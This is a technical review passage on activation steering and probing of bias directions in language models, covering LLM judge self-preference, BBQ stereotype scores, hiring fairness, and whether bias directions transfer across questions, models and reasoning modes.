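On seven datasets, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 30–42%, but this differed from the control by only −8 to 9 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B did favour itself on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where it gave its own losing answers a probability of 62%, 19 points above the control. Over 37,448 comparisons with various judges, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

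On XSUM, the news articles used in the steering study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 voted for their own losing summaries less often than for other models' losing summaries, by 20 points and 23 points respectively. The other models' summaries may have lost by smaller margins, since the summaries were matched only on having lost. The XSUM test didn't include Llama, so it doesn't directly overturn the earlier result.

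Roytburg and colleagues suggest that judges cast most of the undeserved votes because they are uncertain. The judges' votes were about as uncertain for their own answers as for other models' answers, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two, which is consistent with this explanation. A judge could also vote confidently for a wrong answer because it shares the mistake. However, the results were similar when the control included only models that had given the same wrong answer, so a shared mistake doesn't explain the remaining excess.

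Suppose a direction is fitted to verdicts in which a judge chose its own losing answer. If the judge votes for its own losing answer on 40 of 100 questions and for another model's losing answer on 36, authorship accounts for only 4 of the 40 votes, but the training data labels all 40 as biased. The fitted vector will then mostly represent whatever leads the judge to choose a worse answer, such as uncertainty about a hard question. If steering with it flips these verdicts, that doesn't show that the vector acts on self-preference.

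Paired inputs would help here too. A researcher could keep both answers the same and swap only the labels that attribute one of them to the judge. Since the question's difficulty and the answers' quality would stay constant, the difference between the hidden states would reflect the claimed authorship. This method would miss any preference for the judge's own style that doesn't depend on a label. Detecting that preference needs a comparison like the one Roytburg and colleagues made.

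### When "unknown" hides a bias

Steering can also improve a bias score by making the model answer less often. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026; not the *FairSteer* group) found this problem in BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. Each BBQ question has three options, two naming people from different groups and one meaning "unknown". In ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. In the others, the text makes clear which person is correct.

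The bias score for ambiguous questions is

score = answer rate × (2p − 1)

The answer rate is the share of questions where the model names a person, and p is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. If p is 0.5, the model has no overall lean and the score is 0. But the score is also 0 if the model always answers "unknown", however biased its answers would be if it named people.

Here is an invented example with 100 ambiguous questions:

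| | Before steering | Fewer answers, same lean | Fewer answers, stronger lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that name a person | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Answers that match the stereotype | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| p | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

In the middle column, the score halves even though the model leans towards the stereotype as much as before. In the last column, the score falls further, although the model now leans towards the stereotype more strongly.

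Something similar happened when Li, Song and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with a difference of means. On questions about religion, the answer rate fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, while the score barely changed (0.075 to 0.072). But the lean (2p − 1), which is the score divided by the answer rate, rose from 0.09 to 0.15.

The score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The lower answer rate explains about 29% of this drop, because changing only the answer rate and keeping each category's original lean lowers the average score by 0.042. The rest came from a weaker lean among the ambiguous questions that Qwen still answered. Some of that weakening could be a selection effect, because the steered model answered a different set of questions. On questions with a clear answer, the lean fell by only 0.020 on average, and it rose for age and religion.

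Steering made Qwen answer "unknown" more often both on ambiguous questions, where that is correct, and on questions whose answer was in the text, where it is wrong. On the full set of age questions, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 2.1% to 34.8% for ambiguous questions and from 0% to 9.4% for questions with an answer in the text. Accuracy on these answerable questions fell from 65.4% to 47.5%. The extra "unknown" answers account for at most 9.4 points of that 17.9-point drop, so steering also made Qwen name the wrong person more often.

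Steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of 1,500 questions that had a clear answer, across six categories. This average is rough, because the 250 questions sampled per category were not always typical. In the age sample, only 0.4% of answers changed to "unknown".

Across 99 combinations of settings, changes in the answer rate accounted for a median of only 4% of the change in how often the model gave stereotyped answers, though they accounted for more than half in 17% of the combinations. On Llama-3.2-3B, the answer rate hardly changed in most categories, and the score for leaning toward the stereotype on questions with a clear answer fell in all six categories tested. Li, Song and colleagues describe this as a genuine change in preference. But steering also overshot. Every steered score was negative, meaning that the model leaned against the stereotype, and in five of the six categories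 the score ended up further from zero than it had started.

If a judge that compares two answers is allowed to declare a tie, steering could make it declare more ties, which would reduce the number of biased verdicts without making the others fairer. Steering could also push a judge that gives scores towards always giving a 5. This would shrink the gap between clean and cued scores, but also the gap between the scores of good and bad answers.

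### A direction built from gradients

Li, Song and colleagues propose Gradient-Constrained Direction Design (GCD), which tries to change the model's preference between the two people without changing how often it answers "unknown". Instead of comparing hidden states, it uses gradients, which measure how much each option's score would change if the hidden state moved slightly in any direction. The method averages the gradients over many questions:

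- g_A for the option that goes against the stereotype
- g_S for the option that matches it
- g_U for "unknown"

The difference g_A − g_S points in the direction that most increases the first option's score relative to the second's. GCD then removes the part that also affects "unknown". If u is g_U scaled to length 1,

w = (g_A − g_S) − ((g_A − g_S) · u)u

and the final direction is w scaled to length 1. For example, if g_A − g_S is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then w is (0, 4) and the final direction is (0, 1). A small step along it changes the preference but leaves the score of "unknown" the same. A large step may still change it, because gradients describe only small movements.

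To steer, the method uses a version of projection removal with a strength:

h′ = h − α(h · w)w

Setting α to 1 removes the projection onto w. The main experiments used α = 8, which reverses the projection and makes it seven times as large. This could explain much of the damage to the model.

The researchers fitted both kinds of direction on half of the question templates and tested them on the other half. They measured general ability with MMLU and with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B at α = 8.

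| | Unsteered | Difference of means | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "unknown" answers | – | +7.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer | 48.3% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| MMLU accuracy | 54.5% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Perplexity | 11.6 | 101.3 | 12.8 |

GCD clearly did less damage, and its effects on the model's preference for stereotyped answers were mostly smaller and less erratic than those of the mean difference. The mean difference lowered that preference by 0.160 on questions about disability but raised it by 0.283 on questions about socioeconomic status. Because its effects cancelled out across categories, its average change was only −0.004, compared with −0.016 for GCD. Li, Song and colleagues report that GCD therefore changed the preference four times as much, which is misleading because the mean difference produced a larger reduction than GCD in six of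 the 11 categories.

The constraint on "unknown" also made little difference. In a test on age questions, removing a different gradient, or none at all, gave the same small change in "unknown" answers and nearly the same change in preference. The benefit apparently came from using gradients. One possible reason is that GCD moved the hidden states less. The distance a state moves depends on h · w, so two directions with the same α can move it by very different amounts. Comparing directions at equal distances would show whether GCD is more precise or just moves the states less.

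On Llama-3.2-3B, where the mean difference had little effect on the answer rate, GCD did worse. The average change in preference was −0.050 with the mean difference and +0.012 with GCD. So it makes sense to measure the answer rate before choosing a method to control it.

### Costs on unrelated tasks

Huang and colleagues measured side effects on 25 benchmarks, covering areas such as medicine, mathematics, code and common sense. They report almost no loss for Llama-3.3-70B and large losses for Qwen2.5-72B. But the two models were often steered at very different strengths:

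| Type of bias | Llama: strength | Llama: mean change | Qwen: strength | Qwen: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.1 | +0.07 points | 2.2 | −18.96 points |
| Information processing | 0.1 | +0.26 points | 1.8 | −10.80 points |
| Social | 0.1 | −0.85 points | 0.1 | −0.34 points |
| Response | 0.1 | 0.00 points | 0.1 | −1.06 points |

Both models kept nearly all their ability at a strength of 0.1, so the table doesn't show that steering harms Llama less. For Llama, the headline reduction in bias came from much higher strengths, between 1.6 and 3.0. At 0.1, its bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The study therefore doesn't show that steering can greatly reduce Llama's bias with almost no loss of ability, because it measured the large reduction and the small loss at different strengths.

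The rule for choosing these settings was also lenient, requiring a model to keep only half of its original accuracy on a short question-answering test. Large losses on other tests are therefore unsurprising. Qwen's accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, fell by as much as 50.5 points.

Even the averages are hard to trust, because some scores were very low before steering. Llama started at 0.5% on Winogrande, where guessing between two options should give about 50%, and both models started at 0% on a reading test called QuALITY. A score of 0% can't fall further, so including it makes the average loss look smaller. Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, started at 1.5% and rose by an average of 21 points under steering. A change in answer format is a more likely cause than better reasoning.

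Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly by applying their correction to questions without a cue. They used questions that the models had answered correctly, so accuracy without steering was 100% by construction. With steering, it was 94–98% in the five instruction-tuned models, compared with 99% for a random vector at the same strength. The test estimates how many right answers are lost, but it can't detect wrong answers that steering might have fixed.

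Whether this side effect is acceptable depends on how common the bias is. Suppose steering corrects 15% of the answers that a cue has flipped and makes 4% of the correct ones wrong, both within the ranges that Gupta and colleagues found. If f is the share of flipped answers, steering helps overall only when 0.15f > 0.04(1 − f), or when f is above about 21%. If cues flip only 5% of answers, steering would correct about 8 of every 1,000 answers and make 38 wrong.

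*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two Gemma-2 models express a chosen concept in their answers, and measured the side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, and any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. However, removing a bias is a different task from adding a concept to a text, and prompts telling a model to ignore a bias can fail.

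### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Instructions not to discriminate failed in a study of hiring once the prompts became more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés and changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally. When realistic details were added, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

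To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks fitted one direction for race and another for gender at every layer of four open models. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens for each group, using a separate set of machine-written scenarios. They then took the difference between the two means, divided each entry by that entry's standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. While the model runs, the method resets every token's projection onto each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. In early trials, setting the projection to zero had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers, perhaps because their hidden states have unusually large norms.

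Dividing by the standard deviation also reduced the damage to these models, but it leaves part of the difference between the groups. For example, if the means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 4 and 1, dividing gives (0.5, 2), or u = (0.24, 0.97) after scaling. Resetting the projection onto u removes (0.59, 2.35) from the difference and leaves (1.41, −0.35), which is about half as long as the original. A linear classifier could still use this remainder to tell the groups apart. The method still worked, perhaps because the models' decisions depended little on what remained.

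The gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 percentage point in most tests and stayed below 2.5 in all of them. The method also worked when the résumés had no names and suggested race only through alumni networks, either of historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or of predominantly white ones (Georgetown and Emory). The directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways, so this result is good evidence that they represent more than particular names.

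Steering reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

A model that rejected everyone would also show no gap between groups, just as a model that always answers "unknown" shows no bias on BBQ. Karvonen and Marks checked for this in settings where the models had shown no bias, and found that steering changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. But the rate would also stay the same if steering replaced ten strong candidates with ten weak ones. Comparing the decisions on each résumé before and after steering would reveal such swaps, and ratings from experienced recruiters would show whether the new decisions were worse.

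Karvonen and Marks fitted their directions to the candidates' race and gender, without using the model's decisions. The same approach could help with judges. A vector fitted to approving and disapproving reviewer notes, regardless of the judge's scores, would be less likely to include a general push towards lower scores than one fitted only to examples with large score drops.

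## Tests on new questions, other models and step-by-step reasoning

A bias direction is of little use if it works only on the questions used to fit it. Someone who runs a judge may also want to keep using the direction after switching to another model or prompting the judge to reason before it scores. The evidence that a direction still works is fairly strong for new questions and much weaker for the other two changes.

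### New questions and new datasets

The corrections described earlier removed 52–62% of the distance between cued and clean scores. Xu and colleagues call these figures test results in one place but say elsewhere that they fitted the vectors to the same inputs. To find out how much this mattered, they ran a five-fold cross-validation. For each cue, they took the inputs whose scores had dropped by at least two points and randomly divided them into five equal groups. They fitted the vector on four groups, chose its layer and strength on a separate development portion, and corrected the scores in the fifth group, repeating this until each group had been the test group once.

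| Cue | Removed on inputs used for fitting | Removed on held-out inputs | Standard deviation across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 62% | 54% | 4 points |
| Reviewers | 61% | 51% | 3 points |
| Revision | 52% | 45% | 6 points |

The correction kept 84–87% of its effect, so most of the effect was real. The small standard deviations are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because any two of the five vectors share three-quarters of their training data.

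This test uses new questions, but every reviewer note came from the same template, so a vector tied to that template's phrasing would still pass. Researchers could check for this by writing the note in ten ways, finding the vector with some versions and testing it on the rest.

Gupta and colleagues held out each of four datasets in turn. The average AUROC for telling flipped answers from resisted ones was 0.69 for Mistral-7B, 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.76 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.78 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B. The fitted vector did better than random vectors in all 116 combinations of model, bias and dataset.

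Some biases carried over much better than others. In Llama, the vector for an answer suggested by the user reached 0.83, while the vectors for two kinds of misleading worked examples reached only 0.65 and 0.61. Vectors that Gupta and colleagues fitted on different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 for suggested answers, but only 0.23 and 0.22 for the misleading examples. The directions for the misleading examples were largely specific to each dataset, so the average of three approximated the fourth poorly.

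Their steering experiments also used vectors from the other three datasets, so they recovered 7–20% of flipped answers on data that wasn't used to make the vectors. They apparently chose the strength on the same answers they report, but this probably inflated the results very little, because they had only seven strengths to choose from and used one per model.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) tested steering against a different bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. Steering raised a small Llama model's accuracy on syllogisms from 58% to 74%, and the method generalised to some extent to other reasoning tasks. In two models, however, steering at a fixed strength had no useful effect.

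### Predicting which scores will be too low

Projections onto a bias direction could also be used to detect unreliable scores without steering the model. Xu and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a cue would lower a score by at least one point. Its inputs were the projections of the last token's hidden state onto two vectors at each layer, the linear discriminant and the logistic classifier. They trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on new questions from those six and on three other benchmarks: BBQ, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SocialMaze (social reasoning).

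They compared this linear predictor with a richer model and a text-only detector. The richer model starts from 24 features per layer, including the Mahalanobis distance from the clean states and projections onto those states' main components. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. For the text-only detector, GPT-4o-mini read the cued answer and estimated whether a judge would mark it down. The table gives the AUROC of each.

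| Predictor | Development questions | New questions, seen benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projections | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.821 |
| Decision trees | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.751 |
| Text only | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.624 |

For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 scores on an unseen benchmark are too low and the other 750 are good. Suppose also that each predictor's values are normally distributed, with the same spread for both groups. If we set each threshold to catch half of the low scores, the linear predictor would wrongly flag about 73 good scores and the text-only detector about 246.

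The trees did best on the training benchmarks but clearly worse than the linear predictor on unseen ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the trees exploiting features specific to the subject of the question. This is plausible. For example, the "known extremist" label lowered Llama's scores by less than 0.8 points on each of the six training benchmarks but by about two points on BBQ and SocialMaze. A predictor that had learned that the label had little effect would miss many of these larger drops.

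But the extra features can't be the main problem. When Xu and colleagues gave the trees only features based on the two bias vectors, the AUROC fell by 0.087, from 0.918 on the development questions to 0.831 on the full test set, which mixes seen and unseen benchmarks. With all the features it fell by the same amount, from 0.926 to 0.839. The linear predictor's AUROC fell by only 0.029. So the trees' flexibility seems to matter more than which features they use.

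A tree splits each projection at thresholds that suit the training benchmarks. If a new benchmark shifts all the projections upwards, many inputs fall on the wrong side of those thresholds. In a linear predictor, the shift adds the same amount to every input's score. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Xu and colleagues tried six choices of unseen benchmarks, and the linear predictor kept its advantage of about 0.07 in all of them, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.83. However, every choice included BBQ or SocialMaze, and none included school mathematics. They say that they retrained the predictors, but not whether they refitted the bias vectors. If they reused the vectors, some of the supposedly unseen benchmarks had already been used to fit them.

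### Why average precision is misleading here

Xu and colleagues also report average precision, which makes all the predictors look excellent. To compute it, we sort the inputs from most to least likely to belong to a target class. For each member of the class, we find the share of inputs up to and including it that belong to the class, and then average these shares.

Ranking inputs at random gives an average precision about equal to the target class's share of the data. Xu and colleagues define the target class as the inputs with fair scores, which are common. If 90 of 100 scores are fair, a random ranking gets about 0.90. On the unseen benchmarks, the text-only detector had an average precision of 0.928 and the linear predictor 0.967, a much smaller gap than the one between their AUROCs of 0.624 and 0.821.

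The average precision values are also higher than the class imbalance of about one to three reported by Xu and colleagues would allow. If three-quarters of the scores were fair, a detector with an AUROC of 0.624 should have an average precision of about 0.82, again assuming normal distributions. For it to reach 0.928, almost 90% of the scores would have to be fair. Average precision would be more informative with the bad scores as the target class, because users want to find those.

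### A fairer test against text

The text-only detector is a weak baseline because GPT-4o-mini had no training examples, while the linear predictor learned from thousands of labelled inputs. A program that only recognised which of the seven cues an input contained might do much better. Suppose the cues lower 60%, 40%, 35%, 25%, 25%, 15% and 5% of scores by at least a point (invented shares, but roughly in line with the average drops). Ranking inputs by their cue would then give an AUROC of 0.72 without using the answer or the judge's hidden states. The linear predictor may still do better, but part of its success could come from identifying the cue. Reporting the AUROC separately for each cue would show how much.

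The predictor also needs the judge's hidden states for every new input, because its features can't be computed without them. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the predictor could work where hidden states are available only while someone is studying the judge, and not once the judge is in use.

### Comparing directions between models

Two studies report very different similarities between models' bias directions, but the results don't conflict because the studies compared different things. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.01 between the directions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues report cosines of 0.47 to 0.62 between the directions of three smaller judges.

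Huang and colleagues compared the raw vectors. The cosine can be computed because both models use hidden states of 8,192 numbers. But each model started training from its own random weights and developed its own coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the 17th number in one model to correspond to the 17th in the other. A cosine of 0.01 is therefore expected whether or not the models represent the bias in the same way.

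Probes that Huang and colleagues trained on one model and applied to the other had the same problem and were right 49.7% of the time, which is chance. This test used their first set of prompts, in which probes trained and tested on the same model had detected the added instruction almost perfectly. Since transfer failed even for a feature this obvious in both models, the result can't show that the models represent biases differently.

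Xu and colleagues first rotated the models' spaces into alignment using a method called orthogonal Procrustes. It takes the hidden states of two models for the same questions, a_i and b_i, and finds the rotation R that minimises

Σ ‖R a_i − b_i‖²

If the matrix Σ b_i a_iᵀ has the singular value decomposition U D Vᵀ, the solution is R = U Vᵀ, which may include a reflection.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions:

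| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean state, question 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Clean state, question 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Bias direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Before any rotation, the two models' bias directions look unrelated, because their cosine is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), takes both of model A's clean states exactly to model B's. It also takes A's bias direction to (−0.8, 0.6), which is B's bias direction, so the cosine becomes 1. We have to fit the rotation on clean states only, because a rotation fitted to the bias directions could make any two of them match.

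The hidden states of the three judges in the real comparison range from 3,840 to 5,120 dimensions. Xu and colleagues therefore used a random projection to reduce each to 1,024 dimensions before fitting the rotations on 500 questions from MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. They then compared the logistic classifier's vectors from layer 25.

| Cue | Llama and Qwen | Llama and Gemma | Qwen and Gemma |
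|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, favourable | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Reviewers, unfavourable | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Citations, unfavourable | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

By chance, the values would be near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the judges clearly have something in common. The true similarity may be higher, for two reasons. The hidden states for 500 questions span at most 500 of the 1,024 dimensions, so they don't determine how to rotate the rest. Layer 25 is also about four-fifths of the way through Llama but only about halfway through Gemma.

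It is less clear what the judges have in common. A shared direction for low scores would produce similar cosines even if each judge represented reviewers and citations in its own way. Comparing Llama's reviewer vector with Qwen's citation vector would test this. If their cosine were also around 0.5, the shared part would have little to do with the cue.

Even at a cosine of 0.55, pushing along the translated vector would move the state further at right angles to the new model's own vector than along it, so this similarity isn't enough to make the vector portable. Xu and colleagues expect corrections to transfer with a weaker effect, but they didn't test this.

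Huang and colleagues also argue for a shared mechanism because the reductions in bias from steering their two models had a correlation of 0.62 at matching settings. This is weak evidence, because stronger steering generally has a larger effect in any model, so the reductions would be correlated whatever the mechanism. In their experiments, random vectors also reduced the bias about as much as the bias directions did.

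### How post-training shapes the directions

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, a stage called post-training. Gupta and colleagues gave the same prompts to five models before and after post-training. The table shows how many answers a cue flipped, and their share of all answers that either flipped or stayed correct.

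| Model | Flipped, base | Flipped, post-trained | Share, base | Share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54% | 24% |

The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because the base models answered fewer questions correctly and had fewer answers to flip. The share of correct answers that flipped still differs greatly in four of the five models, with Qwen the exception. Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. This might explain why cues already flip its base model's answers, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

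The hidden states changed as well. In the four other models, the directions before and after post-training had an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10. Raw cosines are more meaningful here than in comparisons between Llama and Qwen, because each post-trained model started from its base model's weights and inherited the base model's coordinates.

OLMo's developers released the model at several stages, so Gupta and colleagues could see when the change happened. Most of it happened during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. During this stage, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. By the end of it, the fitted directions already had an average cosine of 0.83 with the final model's directions, and they separated flipped from resisted answers almost as well (AUROC 0.755, against 0.759 for the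 final model).

This is one model's history, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that post-training just makes a model respond more strongly to everything in its prompt. Either way, a direction fitted to one version of a judge may fail after the developer retrains the judge, so the direction needs a new test with every release.

### Judges that reason before they score

If a judge writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its score, the score comes from a hidden state after that reasoning instead of from the last token of the prompt. That state depends on both the prompt and the reasoning, so the cue can also affect the score through what the judge writes, for instance if it writes that most reviewers disliked the answer. Steering the last token of the prompt directly changes only the first token of the reasoning, while steering every token may disturb all of it.

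Step-by-step reasoning doesn't remove the bias. Under the strict prompt, unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 points when it reasoned first and by 0.36 when it didn't.

The most direct test of steering is in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, 2026). They built a benchmark of 470 items, each with a tempting wrong answer, or lure. The items cover 11 kinds of bias, such as ignoring base rates or judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. They also compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of OLMo-3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off.

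The reasoning models usually gave lure answers less often. The rate was 33.2% for Llama and 25.5% for R1-Distill, and it dropped from 19.6% to 0.4% for the larger OLMo-3. R1-Distill still did badly on questions about base rates and joint events.

Liu and Sreedhar then steered along a direction from a linear probe trained on hidden states from before the model began its response. On the three kinds of bias to which the models were most vulnerable, Llama's lure rate rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5, with no incoherent output. In R1-Distill, the same kind of steering at four layers changed the rate only slightly and irregularly, within a range of 5 points. The probe could still read the bias from R1-Distill's hidden states, so this is another case where a direction worked better for detecting a bias than for changing it.

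The reasoning may explain this result, but so may at least two other things. One is that the push was too weak. The 5-point range comes from layer 31, where hidden states are long. In their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues used strengths of 18 to 76 with vectors of length 1 at that layer. In a further test by Liu and Sreedhar, steering near the final answer also had no effect, but it barely changed the model's predictions. They therefore limit their claim to constant pushes of this size, and don't rule out that calibrated or changing ones would have an effect.

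The other explanation is that the two models were trained differently. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the base version of Llama, so the distilled model never went through Meta's post-training. If bias directions largely form in post-training, as Gupta and colleagues found, the two models would likely differ even when neither reasons step by step.

*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) used a test that offers "criminal" as a prejudiced answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer a probability of 0.8%, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave it 58.6%. In the paper's interpretation, learning to reason altered the mechanism that suppresses the prejudiced answer. The same history offers another possible explanation, that R1-Distill never acquired that mechanism.

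Switching reasoning on and off within one model avoids this problem because the weights stay the same. In Qwen3-8B, the directions that Liu and Sreedhar found in one mode didn't transfer to the other. They treat this comparison only as a diagnostic, since the two modes also use different prompt templates. A linear boundary also separated the groups better at some points in the reasoning than at others, so a direction found at one point may not suit another.

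Gupta and colleagues mention a pilot experiment with a similar result, but give no figures. When models reasoned before answering, the bias directions were much weaker and largely at right angles to those for immediate answers.

Huang and colleagues applied their probes throughout the text that the models generated, for up to 256 tokens, to check how well the probes still distinguished prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged it.

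| Type of bias | AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Information processing | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Social | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Response | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Most of the signal remained, but probes for response biases in Llama fell to chance, even though the same type of probe had been almost perfect at the end of the prompt. As before, the probes may only be tracking the wording of the instruction. The figures are also rough because there were only 50 examples per type.

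When a judge reasons before scoring, the obvious starting point would be the hidden state just before it writes the score. A vector fitted there could capture the judge's final leaning, but applying it at that point would be too late to undo errors in the reasoning, and the score might then contradict the judge's explanation.

### Which judges researchers have examined

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't read or change the hidden states of the strongest commercial models.

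The method may also be harder to apply to stronger judges. Unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by less than half as much as Llama-3.1-8B's, and a judge whose scores rarely drop by two points provides few pairs for fitting a direction. A developer with access to such a judge could lower the threshold to one point, but the resulting vector would be noisier.

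## Whether a bias is one linear feature

Most of the studies described so far fit one vector for each bias. Their results support the claims that a linear probe can read the bias from the hidden state and that adding or subtracting a vector can change the score. Neither claim implies that the model represents the bias as a single feature.

Suppose a note about disapproving reviewers affects a judge in two ways. On half of the questions it moves the hidden state from (0, 0) to (4, 0), because the judge suspects factual errors. On the other half it moves the state to (0, 4), because the judge suspects bad writing. Each suspicion lowers the score, but a negative value has no effect:

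score = 6 − ½ max(x, 0) − ½ max(y, 0)

Every clean input scores 6 and every cued input scores 4. The mean difference between cued and clean states is (2, 2), which gives the unit vector v = (0.71, 0.71). All cued states have a projection of 2.83 onto v and all clean states have a projection of 0, so a probe along v is always right. Adding (2, 2) to a clean state lowers its score to 4, just as the note does. So v passes both tests, although the judge has two features and v matches neither.

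Subtracting (2, 2) from (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), which scores 5, so the correction undoes only half of the drop. The corrections by Xu and colleagues also left much of the bias in place. A correction could be incomplete because the bias involves several features, or because the cue shifts a single feature by different amounts on different inputs.

### How widely the individual shifts spread

Xu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the differences between cued and clean states at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the pairs whose scores had moved by at least two points. The table gives the share of the variance that the top components explain together.

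| Cue | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, unfavourable | 47.3% | 78.6% | 89.1% | 95.4% |
| Revision, favourable | 44.2% | 76.0% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Identity, unfavourable | 43.8% | 75.2% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Citations, unfavourable | 41.5% | 73.4% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| Tone, unfavourable | 38.7% | 70.8% | 83.5% | 92.1% |

They conclude that each bias occupies three to five dimensions, and that "the bias direction" is shorthand for the main one. They say these three to five dimensions explain 83–89% of the variance, but that range is for five components, and three explain only 71–79%.

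The larger difficulty is that these figures describe variance around the mean, which leaves out the mean shift itself. For any unit vector u,

average of (u · Δ_i)² = (u · Δ̄)² + variance of u · Δ_i

and the table covers only the last term. If the cue moved every state by exactly (10, 0), the variance would be zero, although one direction would describe the bias perfectly. More generally, if the mean shift has length m and the total variance is T, the mean accounts for m²/(m² + T) of the average squared shift. With T = 25, this is 80% for m = 10 but only 14% for m = 2, and the table could look the same in both cases.

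The figure of three to five dimensions therefore describes how the shifts differ from each other, and one of those dimensions may even be a difference in strength. If Xu and colleagues did centre the data, the first component is such a dimension, because its cosine with the mean difference is 0.94. In that case, one direction describes more than 39–47% of the bias. For example, if the squared length of the mean shift (m²) equalled the total variance around it (T), the first component would account for about (0.94² + 0.44)/2, or 66%, of the average squared shift.

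In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) fitted vectors for eight social biases by maximising Σ(u · Δ_i)². Their formula has no centring step, so this sum includes the mean shift. Reporting the sum for judges, alongside the centred figures, would show how much a single direction misses.

The concentration in a few components is also less remarkable than it looks, because a few components explain most of the variance in ordinary hidden states too. Harmless changes to a prompt might therefore produce an equally concentrated pattern. A small number of pairs can also concentrate the variance, since ten components always explain all the variance among 11 pairs. The scornful tone lowered the average score by only 0.07 points, so perhaps few of its pairs passed the two-point threshold.

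A component's variance also doesn't measure its effect on scores. The second component might represent the question's subject, which could change how the note appears in the hidden state without changing how many points the note takes off. Steering along each component separately would show which ones affect the score, but Xu and colleagues steered only along single summary vectors.

### When steering moves some inputs the wrong way

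If the shifts agree poorly, a vector fitted to their average should steer unreliably. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They fitted a mean difference to 250 examples from each set. Then, on 500 new questions, they measured how steering changed the intended answer's logit minus the other answer's logit.

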